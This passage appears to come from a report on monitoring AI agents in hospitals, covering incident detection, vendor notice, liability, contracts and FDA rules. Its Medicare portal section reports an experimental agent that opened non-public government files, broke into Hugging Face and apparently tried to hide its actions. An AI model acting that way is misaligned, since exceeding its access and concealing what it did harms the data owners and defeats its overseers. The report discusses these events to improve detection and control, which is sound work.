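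Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but Joyce and colleagues point out that most AI in hospitals is invisible to them. A phone agent is more visible, but the man would know only that he had a pleasant conversation and mentioned his stools, not that a nurse should have joined the call.

Some health systems have an AI expert review every safety report that might involve a clinical AI tool. Joyce and colleagues also suggest a thumbs-down button for output that seems wrong or strange, which takes a clinician a second to press and may reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. For the phone agent, the hospital could have its reporting software automatically add the AI flag to any report about a patient who had spoken to the agent in the previous 30 days. Many of those flags would be irrelevant, and someone would have to clear them, but the hospital would no longer depend on a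 busy doctor to ask about a phone call.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days from access to notice

The best-documented recent case of late detection and late notice involved an agent run by OpenAI rather than by a hospital. In June 2026, the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was training and evaluating the agent's model, which was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. It had given the model a research task about government spending on skin medicines, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

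The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
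| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident by searching its records, not through a live alarm. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and OpenAI was looking for other organisations affected. The search covered billions of runs, Information Age reports. It is a much larger version of the search through the phone agent's 40,000 calls, and it shows why a company should look for similar cases after any serious event. The Australian government also missed the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*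 (2026).

The next delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, so the email sat there for almost 36 hours. The news took about another week to get from the agency to the prime minister's office, but OpenAI was not responsible for that delay.

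The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In its public statement 18 days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, IT-Online reports. It still said that no medical records were involved. A vendor shouldn't wait for certainty before it warns a hospital, but it should say in an early notice which questions are still open and when it will send the next update.

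OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. By then, its search had found activity on the sites of three more Australian agencies, though some of the material was probably already public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the company now watches its models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That would be a large improvement on 83 days, but it is one case, as described by the company.

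The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked a government review to consider who should report such incidents, to whom and above what threshold. In November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The recommendations only ask officials to consider time-bound reporting, and they set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, however, reported that companies would have to report rogue behaviour immediately. The government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. Other organisations therefore can't learn from the review why the portal's own monitoring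 failed.

A hospital can keep vendors' warnings from sitting unread in an inbox at little expense. It should give each vendor a phone number that someone answers at all hours, and ask the vendor to call it with a practice warning twice a year. The contract can set how soon the vendor must call about a real problem.

### Preparing for agents that act without authorisation

Hospitals are starting to prepare for AI agents that take actions nobody requested and for agents that nobody approved. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company, in which 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT. A single unapproved note-taker would be enough for a respondent to say yes, so the figure doesn't measure the share of tools that lack approval. Imprivata also sells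 security products, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Still, 28% of the organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were testing them, so even a much lower rate of unapproved deployment would be a concern.

An agent can expose patients' data without breaking into anything. In 2024, an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario, Canada, through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital could have taken two ordinary but effective precautions, removing former staff from the invitation and blocking meeting agents that IT hadn't approved.

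Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, recommends giving approved agents credentials that cover one task and expire after a set time. The phone agent could get a new 20-minute credential for each call, which would let it read one patient's discharge summary and medicines list and file one symptom report. If the agent looked for other information, or a caller tricked it into looking, it could reach only that patient's data. With a permanent login to the whole records system, it could expose the data of every patient in the hospital. Limited credentials would not have helped the man on the blood thinner, because his agent stayed within its permissions.

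The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, concluded that the agent in the Medicare case appeared to try to hide what it had done, Bettelheim reports. If that is right, a hospital can't rely on logs that an agent can edit. The records system should keep its own log of every request, where the agent's account can't reach it.

If an agent takes an unauthorised action, rather than missing a symptom, the hospital's security team should first cancel the agent's credentials, within minutes, and save the logs before anyone restarts the software. The team then works out whose records the agent opened or changed. If the agent altered a dose, the clinical owner must call that patient's nurse without waiting for the security team to finish reading the logs. A hospital that runs only cybersecurity drills may have no clinician on its call list.

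Rural hospitals may find it hardest to respond to the problems that monitoring finds. Bettelheim notes that their tight budgets and overworked staff may make them both most in need of AI and especially vulnerable. Some states are spending federal rural health money on AI, and Utah and Missouri are also focusing on risk management and security training.

### Sharing events between hospitals

The phone agent's 10,000 daily calls would come from about 33 hospitals of this size. With 30 missed bleeding symptoms among them, a typical hospital would have one or none, and would probably attribute a single case to chance. If nurses at all 33 hospitals listened to 20 calls a day, the chance that at least one would hear one of the 30 calls by Tuesday would be about 87%, compared with 13% at the first hospital alone. That advantage is lost unless the nurse who hears the call tells the vendor and the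 vendor tells the other hospitals.

The vendor can do this only for its own product. Hospitals that use different agents built on the same underlying model have to learn from one another. Joyce and colleagues list several ways to do so, including networks such as the Health AI Partnership and the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network, and user groups run by the records software company Epic. These are useful for comparing practices, but regular meetings are too slow for dealing with a fault that is already putting patients at risk.

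Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also automatically share parts of their AI inventories, such as known risks and model versions, and choose which organisations see what. They think this would probably need a new exchange platform. The American College of Radiology's registry already does something similar for certain imaging tools. It receives results automatically, so it doesn't depend on someone recognising an error and writing it up.

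ECRI, the patient safety organisation, has set up a way to report AI events from any kind of tool. It runs alongside an existing programme that has analysed more than eight million general safety reports, according to HIT Consultant. Scott Lucas, an ECRI vice president, said of AI that "we don't yet have a clear picture of its downstream impact in healthcare". A national collection of reports could help, but it will have the same gaps as hospitals' own reporting. For example, if the emergency doctor records the man's bleed as a side effect of his medicine, ECRI won't receive an AI report about it.

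Reports also need enough detail for another hospital to act on them. A report that reads only "AI phone agent missed symptom" is almost useless. If it also gave the agent's release number, the underlying model and the patient's words, with identifying details removed, a nurse elsewhere could try "it looks like tar" on her own hospital's agent the same afternoon.

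## Who is liable for harm, and what do health care customers demand?

If the man whose stools looked like tar had died of a bleed, his family would probably have sued both the hospital and the vendor. It's hard to predict how a US court would divide liability, because the lawsuits over AI in health care that have progressed furthest concern secret recordings and denied insurance coverage. Meanwhile, hospitals use contracts to pass some of the risk to vendors, but many of the terms, such as prompt notice of incidents, are worthless unless someone monitors the agent.

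| Route to liability | What the claimant has to show | How far it has been tested for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician malpractice | A clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and caused the injury | Settled law, but its use for AI agents is mostly scholars' prediction |
| Hospital negligence | The hospital chose or supervised the agent carelessly | Prediction, based on cases about staff and equipment |
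| Product liability | A defect in the vendor's product caused the injury | An early ruling on a consumer chatbot |
| Recording and privacy | Someone recorded or used a confidential conversation without valid consent | Several suits pending, and two vendors failed to have the main claims dismissed |
| Denial of care | An insurer broke its promises about how it decides claims | Contract claims survived an early challenge, with no trial yet |
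| False billing | Someone knowingly claimed public money that was not due | Settlements over older software |
| Discrimination | A patient got worse service because of, for example, national origin or disability | Prediction in health care, with early rulings on hiring software |
| Deceptive claims | A vendor misled buyers about its product | One state settlement, with no court ruling |

### When an agent misses a symptom

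A malpractice claim requires a clinician who did something wrong, and the man never reached a clinician. His family would have to find fault with someone involved earlier, perhaps the doctor who approved the agent's list of emergency symptoms. Malpractice law fits AI scribes and recommendation tools better, because a clinician signs the note or places the order. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that malpractice law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice and harms a patient can be held liable, while one who ignores good advice and gives standard care is fairly safe from liability.

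The family's claim against the hospital looks stronger. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a hospital itself has a duty to provide safe equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises there and enforce adequate policies. Some states don't recognise such a claim, and it's unclear whether a phone agent counts as equipment or something closer to staff. Either way, the family's lawyers would ask why nurses listened to only 20 calls a day, who chose that number and what the hospital did with the results.

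The hospital probably couldn't successfully argue that the agent was responsible for its own words. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed a customer about fares. That was a small Canadian claim about money, so it has no force in a US injury case, but a US court could easily adopt the same reasoning.

In a strict product liability claim against the vendor, the family would have to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the vendor was careless. US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot app maker, over a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. A European Union directive settles the question for member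 states by treating software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026.

Makers of drugs and devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, who was supposed to warn the patient. A vendor whose agent talks directly to patients has no doctor in between, so this defence would probably fail.

All of these claims require proof that the mistake caused the harm. If the man had collapsed five minutes after mentioning his stools, a nurse might not have been able to help him. The trace would show when he mentioned them, which could help either side.

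The hospital and the vendor would also argue over who is responsible. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* found that studies of hospital AI rarely specify who is responsible for what. In one study, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases. A contract can settle this between the hospital and the vendor, but it can't stop a patient from suing both.

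### Suits over recorded conversations

California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. In late November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over a July appointment that a clinic allegedly recorded with Abridge's AI scribe. He learned of the recording when he read his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports the more damaging allegation that Sharp's records falsely stated that patients had consented.

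The suit seeks class-action status and cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, ArcaMax reports. At that rate, a California hospital whose phone agent recorded 300 calls a day without valid consent could face claims of $1.5 million a day, even if all the agent's advice was correct. Sharp declined to comment.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still listed the Sharp suit among active AI class actions in May 2026, along with *Stewart v. Kurien*, which makes similar allegations. According to TechTarget, patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare filed another proposed class action on 8 April 2026, also over Abridge's scribe. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) objects to recording the conversations and to sending them to outside systems for processing. None of the reports describes a ruling on whether any of these allegations are true.

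Vendors can be liable too. ConverseNow sells an AI phone agent to restaurants, and a customer who had ordered a Domino's pizza sued it under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), alleging that it intercepted her call. In August 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). The main dispute was whether the vendor was merely the restaurant's tool or a third party listening in. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) explains that the judge applied a "capability" test, under which a vendor can count as a third party if it is able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

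Otter, whose meeting agent recorded the Ontario physicians, lost a similar argument on 13 August 2026. It said it was an invited participant acting for the meeting's host. According to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*, the judge treated Otter as an eavesdropper because the complaint alleged that it kept the recordings and used them to train its own models. The judge also required plaintiffs to describe what made a conversation confidential. Two who called theirs "private" or "sensitive" didn't meet that requirement, while one who described a call with a medical professional did. Most patients of a post-discharge agent could meet it easily.

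The rulings create a problem for monitoring. After the missed bleeding symptoms, the vendor was supposed to write new test calls and judge criteria from the patients' words. That makes the agent safer, but it also improves the vendor's product for every other customer, which resembles what Otter allegedly did. The safest solution is to tell patients at the start of the call that the hospital and its vendor record and review it to improve the service, and to get their consent. Software can then check that each recording contains the notice and the patient's answer. This check could have exposed the problem alleged at Sharp, where notes apparently recorded consent that patients had not given.

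### Suits over refused care

A lawsuit filed in November 2023 against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a prediction tool that is simpler than an AI agent. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

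The plaintiffs say the company let the tool overrule doctors. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum disputes this and says qualified physicians make the decisions. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the breach of contract claims proceed. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains that these claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court could decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's rules.

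A hospital could create the same exposure by telling patients on its website that "a nurse reviews every call." If nurses listen to 20 calls out of 300, the monitoring records will prove the promise false.

The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is much weaker than it sounds because it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of every 10,000 denials, that would be about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. An insurer could estimate its real error rate by having doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

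By autumn 2026, the court had not yet decided whether to certify a class, which would let the two families represent a much larger group. The plaintiffs want part of their premiums back because, they argue, they paid for human review and didn't get it. They opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

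Humana faces a class action over the same tool. Cigna patients are suing over a different system, which allegedly let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

### Texas and the claimed hallucination rate

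Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts clinical summaries inside hospital records systems. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals used the software. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and that advertising it might have broken the Texas law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces settled in September 2024.

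Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also reports that the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. Even if the advertised rate was right, up to 54 of those summaries could have contained a severe hallucination. A buyer would need to know what counted as severe, who checked and how many summaries they read.

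The Texas attorney general's settlement with Pieces, a health care AI company, requires the company to clearly define the metrics it advertises (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*) or have an outside auditor substantiate its claims (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). The state imposed no fine, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024).

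Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its figure. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can end it after one year if the company asks. The case shows that a state can act on an accuracy claim under an ordinary consumer law, before a patient is injured or a law about AI is passed. Because no court examined the evidence, the case doesn't establish that the figure was false or how much evidence a vendor needs.

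### False billing and discrimination

Under the federal False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly claims public money that isn't due can owe three times the loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a hospital that ignored its own audit results would have a weak defense. The best-known case about clinical software involved deliberate misconduct. Practice Fusion, a US health records company, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million over allegations that included taking money from an opioid maker to design alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids.

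An agent could produce false bills without anyone intending it. Medicare pays for a service that helps patients move from hospital to home, but requires the clinician or their clinical staff to contact the patient within two business days of discharge. If a billing system counted the phone agent's call as that contact, the hospital might be claiming money for work that no clinician did. The hospital can prevent this by checking who made the call before it submits each bill.

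Discrimination law is also largely untested here. The Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by health organisations that receive federal money, and a Spanish speaker whose symptoms the agent kept missing might sue under it. The closest ruling comes from hiring. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge decided in 2024 that job applicants could pursue claims against the company that sold the screening software, as well as against the employers who used it. If courts apply that reasoning to health care, a vendor might have to explain its error rates for each group of patients.

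### Whom the public blames

Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues ran two experiments on how people react when hospital care goes wrong. According to the Institute of Metabolic Science at the University of Cambridge, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when AI was involved than when only a human physician was. The reaction was weaker when physicians actively worked with the AI rather than simply relying on it.

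Considering legal action is very different from suing, and jurors hear evidence that people in an experiment don't. The result should still worry a hospital with a phone agent, because most of the agent's calls involve no physician. Monitoring might soften the reaction if patients regard it as real oversight, but an experiment about physicians at work can't show that a nurse's review the next morning would have the same effect.

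In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 110 of 146 respondents (75%) agreed that the hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results if it used AI without human supervision. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly blamed physicians for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions. It also cites experiments in which mock jurors did not judge physicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched standard care.

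### What hospitals put in the contract

A business associate agreement is the one contract HIPAA requires before a vendor can handle a hospital's patient data. Under the sample wording published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the vendor must use the data only as agreed, protect it, report improper uses and security incidents, and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. For the phone agent, those subcontractors include the model supplier and whoever runs the speech recognition.

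The template has two gaps. HIPAA lets a vendor take up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the hospital, provided the delay is reasonable. HHS suggests that the parties may want a stricter deadline, and most hospitals should set one. The larger gap is that the template covers privacy but not whether the agent works. If the agent misses 30 bleeding symptoms but keeps every recording secure, the vendor has nothing to report under the template.

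Hospitals therefore need separate safety terms. Joyce and colleagues advise them to make vendors disclose product updates, highlight version changes that could affect patient safety and agree on a process for handling safety concerns. The European Union's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI are closer to a usable template. The version for high-risk systems covers logs, accuracy, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit the supplier. A US hospital would have to adapt the clauses because they follow the EU's AI Act.

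The table applies these ideas to the phone agent. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Exposure | Contract term | Monitoring task |
|---|---|---|
| A missed symptom injures a patient | The vendor phones the hospital within an hour of finding a serious miss, and covers the resulting losses | Nurses check flagged calls and the traces of readmitted patients |
| A model update makes the agent worse | 30 days' notice of any change to the model or instructions, and a right to refuse it | The hospital runs its own test calls before each change |
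| Patients did not agree to a recording | The agent gives notice on every call, and the vendor may use recordings only for agreed purposes | Software compares each recorded consent with the audio |
| A vendor's employee or subcontractor exposes patient data | Business associate agreement with notice within 24 hours | The vendor logs and reviews who opens each trace |
| The hospital bills for work no clinician did | Access to records showing who or what carried out each task | Billing staff check a random sample of claims against the traces |
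| The agent serves some groups worse | The vendor reports results by language, age and disability where the data allow | Nurses grade extra calls from small groups |
| The vendor exaggerated its accuracy | A warranty that defines the error, the sample and the graders | The hospital repeats the measurement on its own calls |

An accuracy warranty is easy to write badly because a claim like "the agent is 99% accurate" could refer to words transcribed, questions answered or calls completed. An agent could reach 99% on all three and still miss half the emergencies. A better warranty might promise that the agent will bring in a nurse in at least 98% of test calls that describe an emergency. The hospital's nurses would write those calls. The contract should also state what happens after a failure, such as letting the hospital pause the service free of charge or end the contract without a penalty.

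Audit rights let the hospital, or someone it hires, inspect the vendor's records and tests, but few hospitals have the staff to do this often. A small hospital would benefit more from continuous access to the traces of its own patients' calls than from permission to visit the vendor once a year.

Patients in many states have two or more years to bring a malpractice claim, and children often have longer, so a vendor that deletes its agent's logs after 30 days could leave everyone unable to show what happened. But hackers could steal any recordings the vendor keeps. A reasonable compromise is to keep transcripts, tool calls and version numbers for the full claim period, and delete the audio sooner unless a reviewer has flagged the call. Once the audio is deleted, though, nobody can check the transcript for speech recognition errors.

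Patients may not be able to get the audio even while it exists. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington state judge, in one of the first US rulings on the question, decided that patients had no right to recordings from an AI scribe. The judge compared the audio to a doctor's handwritten notes. Other states' courts don't have to follow the decision, and a patient's right of access is separate from a lawyer's power to demand evidence in a lawsuit. Hospitals therefore can't be sure that the recordings will stay private.

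### Indemnity, insurance and certificates

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Software vendors commonly cap theirs, often at a year's fees. If a hospital pays $300,000 a year for the phone agent and a claim over a missed bleed costs $2 million, such a cap leaves the hospital to pay $1.7 million. Hospitals can ask for a higher cap for injuries and data breaches, but a start-up without the money can't honour the indemnity, so customers also ask for proof of insurance.

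The insurance may not cover AI. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Many technology liability policies, which pay for software failures, also exclude bodily injury. A vendor could therefore show the hospital valid certificates for both policies and still have no cover for the man's bleed. The hospital should read the exclusions and ask the insurer in writing whether it would pay if the agent missed a symptom and the patient died.

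Some insurers are moving the other way. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. Insurers have little claims history for pricing this kind of cover, so they have good reason to ask for monitoring results. A vendor that can show how often its agent misses emergencies should find it easier to get cover than one that can only describe its testing process.

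Private certificates are meant to spare each hospital from investigating every vendor. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and monitors its systems. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor with well-organised records could earn the certificate even if its agent is mediocre.

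AIUC-1 is aimed more directly at agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that also arranges insurance, created it to cover areas such as security, safety and reliability. It requires repeated technical tests and a document review. The company has some reason to test properly because careless certification would lead to expensive insurance claims, but it also earns more by certifying more vendors. Neither certificate replaces a test with the hospital's own patients, and a buyer should at least ask which release of the agent the auditors examined.

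### Does monitoring create evidence against the company?

Some lawyers will object that a hospital that counts missed symptoms is creating evidence for plaintiffs. The UnitedHealth litigation gives them reason to worry. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over much of what the plaintiffs had requested, including records of its internal AI review board, the names of the board's members, staff performance reviews, and documents going back to January 2017. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth had reviewed more than 40,000 documents and produced over 60,000 pages by the time it asked for an extension to 29 April.

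*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) attributes the order's breadth to UnitedHealth's promises about who would decide claims. A company that makes careful promises might face narrower demands. But any hospital sued over a missed symptom should expect lawyers to ask for its monitoring plan, its charts and the emails about them.

Federal law offers partial protection through the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created a privilege for certain safety analyses that hospitals prepare for, and report to, a listed patient safety organisation. The privilege also covers a hospital's own deliberations within the system that feeds those reports. It is based on the idea that staff will discuss mistakes honestly only if their words can't be used in court. The table shows how the privilege would probably apply to the phone agent, though courts haven't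 settled many of the details.

| Record | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The trace of the man's call | Probably not | It is an original record of his care |
| A root-cause analysis written for the patient safety organisation | Probably | The act exists to protect such analysis |
| A monthly error rate that the contract requires | Probably not | The parties produce it for a business purpose |
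| An incident report that state law requires | Often not | Florida's supreme court rejected protection for such reports in 2017 |
| The vendor's own review of the fault | Uncertain | The privilege is for health care providers, though they can share protected work with contractors |

A hospital that keeps an error rate inside the privileged system can't easily use it to enforce an accuracy warranty or warn the public. It makes more sense to keep routine measurements outside, accepting that they may come out in court, and to reserve the privileged system for frank discussion of why a particular patient was harmed. Many states have a separate privilege for peer review, but its scope varies and it may not cover software.

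Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider safe harbours, which would shield organisations from some liability when they share safety information. They leave the design open. A sensible one would protect only hospitals that fix the faults they report, because otherwise it would reward a hospital that reported a danger but did nothing to fix it. Hospitals can't rely on this protection yet, because it is only a proposal.

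Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars claimants from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. If the vendor restores the deleted instructions after the man is injured, his lawyers can't use the correction to prove that the earlier version was faulty. They could still use it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the vendor that no safer version was possible. The rule doesn't protect the reports that led to the fix, but it removes one reason to leave a known fault alone.

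Refusing to look at an agent's traces wouldn't make the evidence disappear either. The agent needs the traces to work, and a patient's expert could search them after a lawsuit begins. Outsiders can also find evidence of harm in a company's results. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge relied on a Senate report which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once it began using nH Predict.

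A hospital that didn't monitor its agents would also have to defend that choice, and showing that other hospitals don't monitor theirs may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the appeal court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Courts have traditionally given more weight to professional custom in malpractice cases, so this reasoning would be stronger against the vendor or the hospital's management than against a doctor.

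The objection is right when the records show a problem but no response. A chart showing missed emergencies rising for three months, with no sign that anyone responded, would be worse in court than no chart, and might support punitive damages. The best defence is to record what was done about each problem, including the reasons for any decision to change nothing. Once the hospital learns of a serious injury, it should also tell the vendor to suspend automatic deletion of that patient's records, because a court can penalise a party for losing evidence it should have kept.

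## Which rules require monitoring in health care?

No US law requires a hospital to monitor an AI agent just because it is one. The strictest duties apply if the agent counts as a medical device. The maker and the hospital must then report certain injuries, and in the European Union and Great Britain the maker must also actively look for problems. In the US, agents that book appointments or draft notes mostly fall outside these rules. They are monitored, if at all, because of contracts, general duties or voluntary standards.

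### When an agent is a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition. One exclusion covers administrative support, including billing and appointment schedules. Another covers some clinical advice, but only if it goes to a health care professional who can independently review the basis for it. The FDA's January 2026 guidance keeps that distinction, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

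The exclusion for clinical advice doesn't cover the hypothetical phone agent, because it talks to patients, but the agent still may not be a device. An agent that reads out a doctor's discharge instructions and writes down the answers for a nurse could be seen as only relaying information. An agent that decides a swollen leg can wait, or sends a patient to the emergency department, very probably is a device. The FDA looks mainly at the intended use, which it infers from the vendor's claims and the product's design, so vendors have a reason to describe their agents as modestly as possible.

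The FDA's August discussion paper says documentation and outreach agents may not be device functions, according to Innolitics. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, notes that the paper doesn't explain which features would make such software a device. A company selling a post-discharge agent therefore has to decide for itself whether the agent is a device, or ask the FDA.

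At least one agent, UpDoc, has gone through FDA review, and the agency cleared it in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a language model that handles the conversation around a fixed clinical protocol, under a clinician's supervision. But MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both statements could be true if UpDoc was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive didn't count a product whose medical decisions follow fixed rules.

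### What US law requires once an agent is a device

A device maker must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

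Suppose the phone agent were a medical device. If the man with tar-like stools had needed a transfusion, both the hospital and the vendor would probably have had to report the incident. If he had turned out to be well, only the vendor would have had to report it, because the same fault could seriously injure another patient. Restoring the old instructions would probably count as a correction made to reduce a health risk, which the vendor must report within ten working days of starting it.

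These rules have the same weakness as hospitals' own safety reports, because the reporting deadline starts to run only when someone becomes aware of the problem. Device makers must also investigate complaints, but that too depends on someone noticing the mistake. The FDA can order a maker to study certain higher-risk devices after sale, but it does this case by case. A vendor can therefore comply with the reporting rules without ever listening to a random sample of calls.

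### Agreeing changes in advance

A maker that changes a cleared device must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the maker needs a new FDA clearance. The vendor that shortened the phone agent's instructions might have judged the edit minor and recorded it in its own files without seeking a new clearance.

A maker can instead choose to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks involved. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without returning for permission. Covington notes that the first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them. For the phone agent, a plan might allow edits to the instructions as long as the new version fetches a nurse in 300 varied emergency conversations. The Thursday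 edit would then have required a test, but it would still have passed if none of the test conversations mentioned "tar".

A plan works less well for changes the maker doesn't choose. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, says the FDA is asking how makers should detect updates to a model supplied by another company. The agency is considering controls over changes that run from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before release. Innolitics proposed rerunning the maker's tests every night, which would be sensible for the phone agent.

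### What the FDA's discussion paper adds

The FDA published the paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not draft guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

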